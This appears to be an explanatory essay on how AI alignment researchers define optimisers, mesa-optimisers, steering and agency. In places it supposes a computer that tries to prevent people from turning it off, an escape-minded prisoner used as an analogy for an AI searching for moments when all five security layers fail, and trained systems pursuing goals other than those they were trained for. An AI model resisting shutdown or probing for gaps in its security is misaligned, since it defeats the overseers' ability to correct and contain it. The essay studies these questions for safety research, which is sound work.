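A controller that doesn't search may be no worse than one that does, because somebody, or some training procedure, may already have solved the problem. One commenter gave the example of a hot tub that is at 60°F when you want it at 102°F. A program could simulate thousands of on-off patterns for the heater, but none would beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. The commenter argued that people search when they can't work out the answer directly. Demski agreed with much of this but pointed out that search is still extremely useful in chess, even though the rules are perfectly known.

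### How close this is to Skalse's distinction

Demski recognised his own distinction in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, but commented that Skalse's definition was more focused and his own was a looser cluster. The two distinctions agree on most examples. A linear program solver selects, in Demski's terms, and is a narrow optimiser in Skalse's, while the finished corridor agent controls in Demski's terms and steers its environment in Skalse's. Both writers allow a single system to belong to both of their categories.

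Skalse's distinction and Demski's differ in some borderline cases. Skalse's first sense covers any program that solves an optimisation problem, including one that finds the top of a curve by setting the slope to zero and solving the equation. That program never compares candidates, so it is hard to call it selection. Demski counts the gambler at the slot machines as a controller, but the gambler leaves the machines exactly as they were, and so steers the environment only if we count the winnings as part of it.

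The two pairs also differ in that Skalse's senses concern facts about a system and its surroundings, while Demski came to suspect that his depended partly on the observer. The same chess program looks like selection to an engineer studying its tree of moves and like control to the person playing against it.

The distinction is also useful in practice outside AI safety. Demski complained in the same comment that researchers often invent a control method, test it in a simulation, and then "improve" it in ways that make sense only for selection. In a simulation they have access to the whole environment and can optimise it more directly, which they couldn't do with a real robot.

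### Maps, territories and stored answers

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a replacement for Demski's distinction in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021). Suppose you have a pile of rocks and want the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. You could search the territory, meaning the rocks themselves, by putting them on a balance one at a time, throwing out any that are too heavy and keeping the best so far. Or you could weigh them all first, type the weights into a spreadsheet and run the same steps on the numbers, which would be a search on a map of the rocks.

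The spreadsheet takes more work and introduces new errors, such as a typing mistake or a scale that drifts. But you can make it before you know the question, and reuse it later to find the lightest rock. Wentworth thinks this explains why searching in a map seems more powerful and more like what an agent does. He also thinks it underlies Demski's distinction, because possibilities that never happened exist only in a model.

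One commenter objected that a spreadsheet is also a physical object, so the only difference is where the information is stored. That may be true, but the location still affects how widely a system can use the information. Another commenter pointed out that a map helps only if its maker recorded the right things. For example, a list of rocks' weights doesn't help someone find the most beautiful rock.

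Beren Millidge distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation by when the computation happens. A direct optimiser computes the best answer, or an approximation to it, while it is running. An amortised optimiser applies a function that it learned earlier from data. A direct optimiser for chess can look further ahead if it has more time, but a network that outputs a move in one pass cannot use the extra time. The amortised system is fast but needs a great deal of training data, perhaps millions of games. Real systems often mix the two.

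A purely amortised system isn't a mesa-optimiser by the 2019 definition, even if it learned by copying a direct optimiser's answers and almost always gives the same ones. The critics of the definition based their argument on systems like this.

### A network that looks for keys

Matthew Barnett made two objections in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). One uses a toy environment he had designed, a maze containing keys and chests. An agent earns a reward for opening chests and needs a key to open each one. If the training mazes have plenty of chests but few keys, "go to the nearest key" is a good rule for earning rewards.

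Barnett imagines a simple network whose learned rule is to follow the wall when no key is in sight and move closer to a key when it detects one. The network passes its input through its layers once and never looks ahead along different paths. The only comparison comes at the end, when the program takes the action with the largest output. The rule explains everything the agent does, although someone watching might think it was searching for ways to get more keys.

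In a maze with many keys and one chest, such a network could go on collecting keys it has no use for. The theory of mesa-optimisers is supposed to explain this kind of failure, but the network isn't a mesa-optimiser. Researchers later ran experiments with keys and chests, but Barnett's argument requires only that such a failure be possible. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalisation", meaning that a system trained for one thing does something else after deployment, and that we would rather it had simply failed.

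His other objection was that people don't meet the definition either. He thought the brain considers three or four alternatives at most before an ordinary action, after habits and rules of thumb have narrowed the options. He also doubted that it compares even those few against an explicit objective. Yet humans are the standard example of mesa-optimisers, with evolution as the base optimiser. He argued that if humans are dangerous and aren't mesa-optimisers, then a dangerous failure doesn't require a mesa-optimiser.

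One commenter replied that the 9/11 attackers must have searched through plans and picked those that served an objective. Barnett accepted that such deliberate planning might count, but said he meant typical behaviour, such as walking around, looking for food and working at a job. The commenter also asked why an objective stored in the connections between neurons shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett answered that an explicit objective is one you could easily extract, and predicted that nobody would find it easy to extract a consistent one from a human brain.

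### The prisoner who plans for an hour a day

Steven Byrnes answered the objection about humans by comparing three hypothetical prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, and she eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as it helps her get out. Carol reads library books and talks to people. She would walk out if she found an open door, but she isn't looking for one. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends about half an hour, in scattered moments, watching the guards and learning the layout, and another half hour before bed thinking hard about how to break out.

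Bob is much more like Carol as a person, but much more like Alice from the prison designer's point of view. Suppose the prison has five layers of security and each works 90% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all five fail together with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so Carol will almost certainly stay inside. But Alice and Bob will look for a situation in which all five layers fail at once, so that calculation doesn't apply to them. Alice may find one sooner, but Byrnes considers that a difference of degree.

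He concluded that we should ask whether explicit optimisation for a bad goal accounts for any appreciable part of a system's behaviour, rather than all of it. This answers Barnett's point about ordinary human life quite well, since a person who acts from habit all day may still plan a burglary in the evening. But Bob is dangerous because of the half hour he spends searching, so the example supports weakening the search requirement rather than removing it. It also doesn't cover the key-seeking network, which never searches.

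### Hubinger's reasons for keeping search

Evan Hubinger had a practical reason to prefer a definition based on mechanism. If dangerous models contain a search, researchers might be able to isolate the part of a model that holds the objective and inspect it. He told Barnett that the models he worried about most seemed to search internally, at least to the extent that humans do, though he was "definitely uncertain" about it.

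In *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Barnett tried to find a case where this plan fails. He described a spacecraft that learns to land in a simulator where the landing pad is always red. A landing pad is defined by the pair of flags around it, but the craft learns to identify it by colour. Its program is a list of cases: if there is red ground to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if the red is to the right, it swaps the numbers; and if the red is directly below, it runs both at 35%. After deployment, this craft would fly competently into a red crater and ignore a blue landing pad.

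Barnett knew that three rules won't cause a catastrophe. He argued that the same outer list could call very powerful subroutines, for proving theorems or finding the fastest route to Paris. Some of these might search, but the fault would still be in the list that chooses between them. An inspector could therefore find a good route-finding objective inside the system and miss why the system was going to Paris.

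Hubinger thought this was just optimisation with an objective in several pieces, and that a list of cases is easy to read. Barnett replied with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if tails. You could invent an objective that this person maximises, but you could also say a calculator maximises the chance of showing whatever its code makes it show, and an inspector would learn nothing new from an objective that only restates the program.

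Hubinger was more worried about a system whose objective and search keep changing each other, because its objective would be hard to disentangle. He thought humans might be like this. He also stayed with search because he suspected that a system needs to optimise to have abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, even though simple examples like the lander's were easy to construct.

These are separate arguments, and the definition needs both, because inspecting the objectives of searches is enough only if every dangerous model contains a search. Rohin Shah made a similar point in the discussion of Barnett's earlier post. He said that the argument that AI is risky doesn't depend on how anyone defines a mesa-optimiser, but that the proposed solutions often do. A tool that looks for an objective in a network's parameters might not work on a system like Bob.

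### From brute force to a lookup table

Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) separates mesa-searchers from mesa-controllers. A mesa-searcher is a trained model that runs an internal optimisation algorithm, such as a planner, to pursue an objective. A mesa-controller is a trained model that steers effectively towards an objective by any method. Every mesa-searcher is therefore a mesa-controller, and so is a model that works like a thermostat or one that has memorised many effective moves.

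He thought the wider term was more useful. If a mesa-searcher and a mesa-controller are equally effective, they are equally worrying, because the consequences are the same. And if controllers that don't search turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case of the same problem, and there's no reason to leave them out.

He also doubted that anyone could say where search stops. He listed six kinds of strategy, from brute force to a lookup table, with no obvious break between them. A small pricing problem shows how gradual the change is. A market stall sells a − x cups of lemonade at x pence each, where a is higher on hot days, so it takes in x(a − x) pence. If a is 74 today, the best price is 37 pence, which brings in 1,369 pence.

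| Strategy | How a program could set today's price |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search | Work out the takings at every whole price from 0 to 100 and keep the best |
| Heuristic search | Start near yesterday's price and keep moving to a better neighbouring price until there isn't one |
| Binary search | Check whether takings are rising or falling at the middle of the range, discard the wrong half, and repeat about seven times |
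| Calculus | Set the slope, a − 2x, to zero, which gives x = a/2 = 37 |
| Decision tree | Charge 40 if a is above 50, otherwise 20 |
| Lookup table | Read off the price stored for a = 74 |

The top row is clearly a search and the bottom row clearly isn't. Binary search still goes through prices, but it eliminates most of them without checking them. The calculus method finds the exact best price for every value of a without trying any. The decision tree does even less calculation but still brings in 1,360 pence today. It would also have an answer tomorrow if a were 75, which the lookup table might not. A method can therefore perform well without doing anything recognisable as search. Demski proposed including all six methods instead of continuing to look for a dividing line.

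The 2019 definition depends on that line, though. Training may also favour the lower half of the table. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that search takes up computing time and memory that a network could use for a better policy. It adds that this argument applies only to inner search, and that training might still select for control.

Demski took one rival criterion seriously, namely whether a system explicitly represents its objective, with or without a search. A network without a stored goal might learn a bad habit because it happened to work in training, but there would be little reason to expect its next bad habit to serve the same end. A system with a stored goal could misbehave in many ways that all served that goal. This is probably the best argument for looking inside a system. One commenter replied that a goal can also exist as a set of interlocking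 habits that together have the same effect. The commenter suggested that people sometimes arrange their lives this way when they don't want others to see what they value.

### Is every competent policy a mesa-controller?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had the opposite complaint about Demski's term. He couldn't see what "mesa-controller" excluded, and asked whether it just meant "capable". He preferred to say "competent policy", and then add that some competent policies search, some learn, some do both and some perhaps do neither.

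Demski replied with an amendment that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic, meaning concerned only with its immediate output. Suppose a model answers questions extremely well but gives each answer without regard to what happens afterwards. It is highly competent and may even be misaligned, but its answers don't collectively steer the world in any direction.

Demski admitted that he didn't know which sense of "myopic" he wanted, and his examples show why the choice is difficult. A thermostat keeps a room warm by reacting to the present temperature, without looking ahead. The corridor agent with stored moves doesn't consider the future either, although training chose those moves for their eventual reward. If "not totally myopic" means that a system must consider later consequences, it excludes the thermostat-like strategies that Demski introduced the term to cover. If it means only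 that the outputs have a cumulative effect in one direction, it comes very close to Skalse's definition of steering.

Ngo suggested "mesa-agent" instead. Demski said he used to define an agent as something that searches internally to control something external, though he thought this might be too restrictive. Ngo liked the definition anyway, and remarked that evolution searches through repeated control, while humans "control using a process of iterative search".

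### Three levels of worry

In the discussion of Barnett's post, Shah had already offered a way to sort these disagreements. He described three things people might fear from a trained model, each more specific than the last. The delivery company's route planner from earlier can illustrate them.

- **Any bad generalisation.** The planner behaves harmfully in some situation that training didn't cover. It might send every van into the same car park whenever it snows.
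- **Goal-directed bad generalisation.** The planner's behaviour outside training makes sense as the pursuit of a goal, and the goal isn't the one it was trained for. It keeps finding the shortest road, around any obstacle, long after short roads have stopped being quick.
- **Explicit search.** The planner contains a model of the streets, a formula that scores distance, and an algorithm that searches for the route with the best score.

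Shah thought that the 2019 paper led most readers to worry about explicit search. He wanted them to worry instead about goal-directed bad generalisation, and to test their safety proposals against it. He thought a proposal probably wouldn't work against every possible bad generalisation, but he didn't consider that alone a reason to abandon it.

One of the paper's co-authors basically agreed, and admitted using "mesa-optimiser" for the goal-directed case even though the written definition ties it to search. The co-author separated two claims in the paper and was happy to drop the first, that optimisation is a good description of agents. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that a system's own goal will in general differ from the criterion used to select it, whatever the right account of goals turns out to be. This claim would still apply to humans even if Barnett is right that they hardly search.

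Barnett thought the claim could follow from simply redefining a mesa-optimiser as anything that it helps to treat as having goals, as in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". The co-author wanted a term that didn't depend on any view of what goals are, and added that there was more to goals than interpretation, since neuroscientists can study how motivation works in a brain.

The claim that a trained system can pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on, whether or not it searches, seems the most defensible part of the theory, because none of the counterexamples in the debate refute it. One network was rewarded in training for opening chests but learned to go after keys, and the claim applies to it even if it only follows a rule of thumb. But this claim is also weaker than the one it replaces. Someone inspecting a system has no particular structure to look for, and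 the claim assumes that we can tell when a system has a goal.

### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

More recent writing hasn't settled the question. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) divides definitions of goal-directedness into behavioural and mechanistic ones, and finds problems with both. Both kinds start by treating the agent as one node in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilistic links between them. The paper argues that a finding of goal-directedness may therefore show only that the researcher's model fits the system. If this is right, researchers who look inside a neural network still have to choose an interpretation. The paper recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

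In a forum exchange titled *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, one respondent was asked for the accepted threshold for being an optimiser and called it an open research question. The respondent suggested treating optimisation as a matter of degree, based on how reliably a system reaches the same target from different starting points and despite different obstacles.

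Ngo returned to Demski's distinction in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026). He proposes thinking of an intelligent agent's goal as a model of how the world should be. The usual approach treats it as a formula that scores every possible world. A rocket fixed on a target checks whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by various distances. Similarly, an architect with a cathedral in mind can keep moving the building closer to that ideal, even if they can't rate every other possible cathedral.

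Ngo thinks this works best when the agent is already near its goal. A chief executive can keep a company on a steady course, but a teenager who wants to become a chief executive first has to select a plan. This suggests that selection is an outer loop that picks the goal, and control is an inner loop that carries it out. He also suggests that the standards people use to select come from another control process, in which they hold on to a picture of themselves as successful or good and choose the plans that fit it.

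On this account, something that doesn't search could use a search as a tool, like the route-finder in Barnett's list of cases. The account is speculative, and Ngo himself calls it inchoate. One commenter also disputed his use of Demski's terms, because the teenager can't try out several careers and keep the best. The commenter's example of real selection was a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all for her coach and asks which was best.

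## What is the environment of a system that was not trained by reinforcement learning?

To apply Skalse's second sense of "optimiser", a system that steers its environment, we have to decide what counts as the system's environment. A commenter on *Two senses of "optimizer"* noticed that Skalse seemed to use the word "environment" as reinforcement learning does, and asked what it meant elsewhere. What is the environment of a SAT solver, or of a mesa-optimiser that training has turned into a SAT solver? Another commenter doubted that anyone could define "environment" without being arbitrary, and found it easier to think about everything an optimiser affects. But what an optimiser affects depends on its surroundings. The commenter imagined a computer wired so that running any optimiser's code would cause a power surge and blow a fuse, in which case every optimiser would change its environment.

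### How reinforcement learning draws the line

In reinforcement learning, nobody can state a problem without specifying an environment. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* does this with a function

p(s′, r | s, a),

which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r if the agent takes action a in state s. Once somebody has chosen the states, actions and rewards, this function describes everything in the problem that the agent can influence. To see whether the agent steers, we can check which states its actions make more likely.

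The boundary between agent and environment is rarely the surface of a body. In the chapter, a robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton, because anything the agent can't change arbitrarily lies outside it. The reward calculation is outside too, even if it runs on the robot's own computer. The boundary depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows, since a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

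This leaves a lot of choice. An exercise in the chapter suggests that a driver's actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, twitches of muscles, torques on the tyres, or choices of destination. Each option produces a different environment, and the exercise asks whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one.

Jiang (2019) pointed out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that value functions also depend on whether researchers treat a pre-processing step as part of the agent or part of the environment. Suppose a faulty part in the corridor agent from earlier reverses one move in five at random. If we count the part as environment, "right" in cell 3 is a command that works four times in five, and its value is about 0.95. If we count it as agent, the action is whatever move actually happens, and moving right from cell 3 is worth exactly 1. The agent ends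 up in the same cells either way. Jiang also analysed Fitted Q-Iteration, a standard learning algorithm, in a way that gives the same guarantees wherever the boundary is, so at least some results don't depend on the choice.

### AlphaZero and the chessboard

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations of the game, favouring moves that it has rarely tried, that have a high probability, and that have led to positions with good estimates. It then chooses the move to play according to how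 often the simulations used each option. Gradient descent later brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the proportion of simulations that used each move.

So AlphaZero runs an optimisation algorithm. It also steers against strong opposition. In a 100-game chess match, it lost no games to Stockfish, a champion program, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 70 million.

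The environment that a chess engine steers is the board. Stockfish would play worse on a slower computer, but no legal move slows a computer down, and the positions AlphaZero searches contain no information about computers. A longer search finds better chess moves but still covers only positions in the game.

Even here, we can draw the boundary in more than one way. In training, AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides, so two descriptions of the same games are true. If we draw the boundary around White, Black is part of the environment, and White's moves push the game towards a White win. If we draw it around both players, the program as a whole favours neither colour.

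### Three boundaries for a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Developers first pretrain it on a fixed collection of text, without reinforcement learning or a list of states and actions. They often use reinforcement learning afterwards to turn it into a chat assistant, but the environment in that training may include only one reply and a score. There are at least three other places to draw the environment's boundary.

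The first boundary puts only the training text outside the model. Suppose a document contains "the cat sat on the sofa", and after "the cat sat on the" the model gives "mat" a probability of 60% and "sofa" 5%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual word, here −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the word had been "mat", the loss would have been about 0.5. Gradient descent uses the loss to adjust the parameters. But the model's next input is "the cat sat on the sofa" whatever it predicted, because its outputs don't change the text. With this boundary, the model can't be an environment-steering system unless its predictions somehow affect text it sees later. It could still be a narrow optimiser, because it might run an internal search to make its predictions.

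In conversation, the model's later input includes its earlier words and the user's replies, which depend on what the model wrote. If we count the user and the conversation as the environment, the model can influence it, but influencing it isn't enough to count as steering. A model that translates menus affects what people type next, but not in any particular direction. A model would be steering if it always got people to buy travel insurance, whatever they first asked about and however often they changed the subject.

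With the third boundary, the environment is the physical world. A running model draws power and heats a chip, and it did so during pretraining too, so by this standard it has always acted on its environment. But it doesn't steer the temperature. Long replies produce more heat than short ones, but the model doesn't write differently when somebody opens a window and the chip cools. We would have reason to call it steering if its replies got longer whenever the chip cooled and shorter whenever it warmed.

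Whether a given set of parameters can steer therefore depends on where the boundary between system and environment is drawn. Without changing the parameters, a developer can give a model the ability to steer by connecting a keyboard and a screen, and can enlarge its environment further by adding a web browser.

### Does every solver act on its surroundings?

Some of Skalse's commenters thought that the physical boundary undermined his distinction. Their objection draws on a wider complaint that theories of ideal agents often put the agent outside its world. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by considering every environment in a very broad class of computable ones. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game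 is simulating them.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this clean separation as the usual assumption in single-agent reinforcement learning. The assumption fails if the environment contains a second AIXI, because that environment is outside the class AIXI considers. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call for a theory of "embedded" agents, which are smaller than their environment and made of the same kind of parts.

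One commenter said that Skalse's distinction rested on the same mistake. A SAT solver's algorithm works on variables and formulas, but the solver runs on a computer whose physical states represent them, and it produces an answer by rearranging matter. The commenter concluded that every narrow optimiser is an environment-steering system that engineers have confined to a small part of the world. The confinement could fail through side effects or because the task gradually grew, and the commenter thought that a large part of AI safety was about such failures.

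In the post, Skalse anticipated a version of this objection, that both kinds of optimiser steer and differ only in whether the target is a state of the computer or of something outside it. He answered by comparing a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. Power alone can't explain the difference between them, because the first might be the better solver. The target's location can't explain it either, since Skalse describes the second as optimising the state of the computer it runs on.

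Skalse's example shows that the two categories are different. It doesn't show how to tell which kind of computer you have, because Skalse stipulates that the second one resists. It also doesn't show that a computer of the first kind will never turn into the second. Skalse said in the comments that he hadn't really argued for or against that possibility.

Another commenter thought that a solver steers its surroundings only if it gets feedback from the real world. The objector answered that all feedback is about the real world, because a computation can't run anywhere else. The commenter replied that any computer changes its surroundings by running, but a system that steers its environment has to bring about a certain state systematically. A program that looks for the shortest tour of some cities may warm the room, but it doesn't keep the room at a particular temperature. The commenter's reply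 seems to answer the objection better than Skalse's two computers do. The commenter added that if all a program's feedback comes from inside the computer, it has an incentive to optimise only states of the computer.

A program can still steer the states of the computer it runs on, though. A solver reliably brings the memory cells that hold its answer into a particular state, so if we count those cells as its environment, it is an environment-steering system. But so is a program that only writes the number 7 into a cell, whatever the cell contained before. By that standard, almost every working program steers its environment, and we can no longer use the term to distinguish Skalse's first computer from a pocket calculator. Skalse accepted that narrow optimisers can be seen as environment-steering systems of a sort, but thought this view misleading in many cases. He wanted people to examine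 how far the distinction "leaks" in each case.

The objector also warns, more convincingly, that people might decide a system is a narrow optimiser and then stop worrying about its other effects. A commenter who defended the distinction agreed that it doesn't make anything safe, but wanted a quick way to say that a program is good at one formal problem and does nothing else interesting. Even a brute-force search might not fit that description, because for some problems, evaluating a candidate solution could mean running a system that steers its environment.

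### Optimising without an agent and an environment

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint tries to define optimisation without drawing a boundary between an optimiser and what it acts on. He considers the whole physical system that contains both, and calls it an optimising system if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

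One of his cases is a computer finding the square root of two. The program tries to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible by gradient descent, so at each step it replaces its estimate x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

If the first estimate is 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. The estimates then rise slowly towards 1.41421. Suppose somebody interrupts the program when it has reached 1.4 and changes the estimate to 3. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates fall back towards the same answer. Flint points out that this is unusual for software. If you overwrote an important variable in a web server while it was handling a request, the server would probably crash or give the wrong result.

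The program reaches the right answer from any positive first estimate up to about 15. Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number, which isn't quite right for this code. If it starts at 0, the slope is zero and the program stops at once. If it starts at −1, it finds the negative root. If it starts at 23, it jumps to about −25 and then gets further away at every step. These limits fit Flint's more general point that every basin of attraction has an edge.

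His example of a ball in a valley involves no computation. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if somebody kicks it on the way, but a barrier on the slope will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so adding one makes the system robust to more kinds of disturbance. It also makes the system more fragile in one way, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the top.

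Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target without stopping it from being an optimising system. The robot is retargetable, but the ball on its own isn't. He suggests that this may be close to what people mean by an agent.

We can still say which part does the optimising in the robot's case, but not in a tree's. A tree grows towards its full size even if it loses some branches, and may grow a new trunk if somebody cuts it down, but no part of it optimises another part. Flint treats Filan's example of the liver in a similar way. A person trying to make money forms an optimising system together with the economy, and the liver is a necessary part of that system. The optimising belongs to the whole system and not to any one part, much as a planet and its star orbit each other.

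This definition settles the argument about solvers. The computer that finds the square root of two is an optimising system because of what happens in its memory, and nobody has to decide whether the memory is its environment. But the definition also puts the computer and the robot in the same category, although only the robot moves anything outside itself, and Skalse wanted to distinguish these two cases.

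The definition also makes it harder to ask about one part of a system. Suppose a programmer fixes bugs with the help of a chatbot, and they reach working code from many different starting points. Together they are an optimising system, but someone responsible for the chatbot's safety wants to know whether the chatbot is pushing towards an outcome of its own.

*Optimizer*, a short page on the theory of agents, proposes a way to find the part of a system responsible for optimisation. If two states of the system differ only in one region, and only one state leads to optimisation, that is good evidence that the region is an optimiser. The page expresses doubt that this is enough, and the liver example supports that doubt. If two worlds differ only in whether a man's liver works, his bank balance grows only in the world where it does, so the test would count the liver as an optimiser after all.

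### How small is a small target?

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but doesn't say how small. He excludes the bottle cap because its target set and basin both consist of all the arrangements with the water inside. He also considers the whole universe, which drifts towards disorder. Since almost all possible arrangements of matter are disordered, the target is nearly as large as the basin, and he concludes that the universe either isn't an optimising system or is an extremely weak one. Yudkowsky's formula could make the size requirement a matter of degree. A target a quarter the size of the basin would score 2 bits, and one almost as large as the basin would score close to zero.

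Flint's definition removes the boundary between agent and environment, but an observer still has to choose the target and the basin. Flint says that a satellite isn't an optimising system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit if something knocks it off course. But if the target is "wreckage on the ground", a satellite in low orbit does qualify, since drag from the thin air eventually brings it down from a wide range of orbits.

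At the extreme, an observer could claim that a system was optimising for exactly what happened. *Defining optimization*, from the same site as *Optimizer*, says that a good definition has to explain why this claim is wrong, though it doesn't treat the claim as a serious threat to a definition. It accepts simple cases such as the ball in the valley, since it counts systems with attractors (sets of states towards which a system settles) as optimisers, if boring ones. It reserves "agents" for the more interesting class.

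A reviewer of Flint's essay thought his definition was just the definition of an attractor and left out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer worried that without this condition, the study of "optimisation risk" would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, although these problems need very different solutions.

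Learning is a sensible requirement for an agent, but adding it doesn't fix the definition of steering. The corridor agent with a fixed table has stopped learning and still reaches cell 4 from every other cell. A trained model whose parameters no longer change might keep pushing people towards an outcome. The reviewer also suggests ranking outcomes from better to worse instead of dividing them into targets and non-targets. That would help with Flint's example of making money, where there is no highest bank balance to reach.

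### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argued that choices like these are unavoidable. They started from a standard account in which a system has agency if it meets four conditions, and argued that an observer has to make a separate choice before judging each one.

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is an individual | Where its boundary is | A stick could be part of the person holding it or part of their surroundings |
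| It is the source of its own actions | Which variables to include in a causal model | A wrecking ball knocks over a wall, and we look for the cause outside the wall |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20° could have the goal of setting 20° |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule responds differently to different inputs, but always the same way to the same input |

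Together these choices make up a reference frame, and any measurement of a system's agency depends on the frame. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One possibility, which they take from Dennett, is to prefer the frame that best explains or predicts what the system does. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, with no rigorous definition of a frame and no formal proof.

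*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that if an external agent has to define the boundary between a system and its surroundings, there is an infinite regress, presumably because another agent would have to define that agent's boundary. This could be a serious problem for a theory of how agents come to exist. It matters less for classifying software, because an engineer can identify a set of parameters and the equipment connected to it without first defining the engineer's own boundary.

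The comparison with physics suggests that Skalse's distinction can hold even if it depends on the frame of reference. A passenger on a train is still relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, but there is still a difference between moving and standing still. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency.

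On their argument, whether a system steers its environment depends on where we draw the boundary between them, but steering is still different from solving a problem. If the boundary is the computer's casing, Skalse's two computers differ, because only the second resists the person at the switch. A different boundary can change how we classify a system, as it did with the solver's memory cells. Even then, the two categories remain distinct, because the corridor agent with its stored moves steers without running an optimisation algorithm.

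The first sense depends much less on the boundary, although we still have to interpret a computer's physical states as variables before we can say that it runs an optimisation algorithm.

Some boundaries are also more useful than others for a given purpose. For a company worried about what its chatbot does to customers, the right environment includes the customers, and the solver's memory cells are irrelevant. If the company tests the chatbot only in typed conversations, it learns only whether the chatbot steers those conversations. Once somebody connects the chatbot to an email account, its environment includes people who never typed anything to it, and the company has to test it again.

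## Can steering be recognised from behaviour?

A company that counts its customers as part of a chatbot's environment still has to find out whether the chatbot steers them. The natural method is to record what the chatbot does and look for an objective that its behaviour maximises. Such an objective is evidence of steering only if it is simpler than the behaviour, or if it predicts behaviour that the observer hadn't already seen. Without one of these conditions, finding an objective proves nothing, because the useless objective "do exactly this" fits any behaviour, even a brick's.

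### Simplicity and prediction

Suppose an observer watches the robot that moves along a line, up to 3 units at a time, and sees it move forward 3 from positions 4 and 7, back 3 from position 15, and back 2 from position 12. A rule that only lists these four moves fits them all but implies nothing about position 20. The rule "get as close to 10 as possible" also fits, and it stays one line long however many moves the observer records. It implies that the robot will move back 3 from position 20 and back 1 from position 11. If the robot does so, the observer has some reason to think that it steers towards 10.

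A simple description in terms of an objective isn't enough on its own to identify an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues to call a system an agent if an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. This can't work for a system that makes a single choice between two options, because the full description is already as short as it can be. It could also misclassify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe.

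Prediction has limits too, because different objectives can lead to the same behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* uses the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese and no other food, it would make the same run in each case. Swapping the cheese for bread would settle only one of the many possible questions about what the mouse wants.

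### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test that counts a system as an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would change its price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock in a pipe fails, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

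Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese should start choosing left. The mouse has to be able to learn about the change, so the experimenter keeps the new ice in place over many trials and waits for its behaviour to settle.

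The same kind of experiment can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply this reasoning to systems that recommend content. Some researchers worry that such a system could push people towards extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. One suggested remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. But if developers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, which suggests that it still steers them. The argument rests on a diagram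 and has not been tested here on a real recommender, but it addresses a question close to the company's question about its chatbot.

A thermostat fails the test. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

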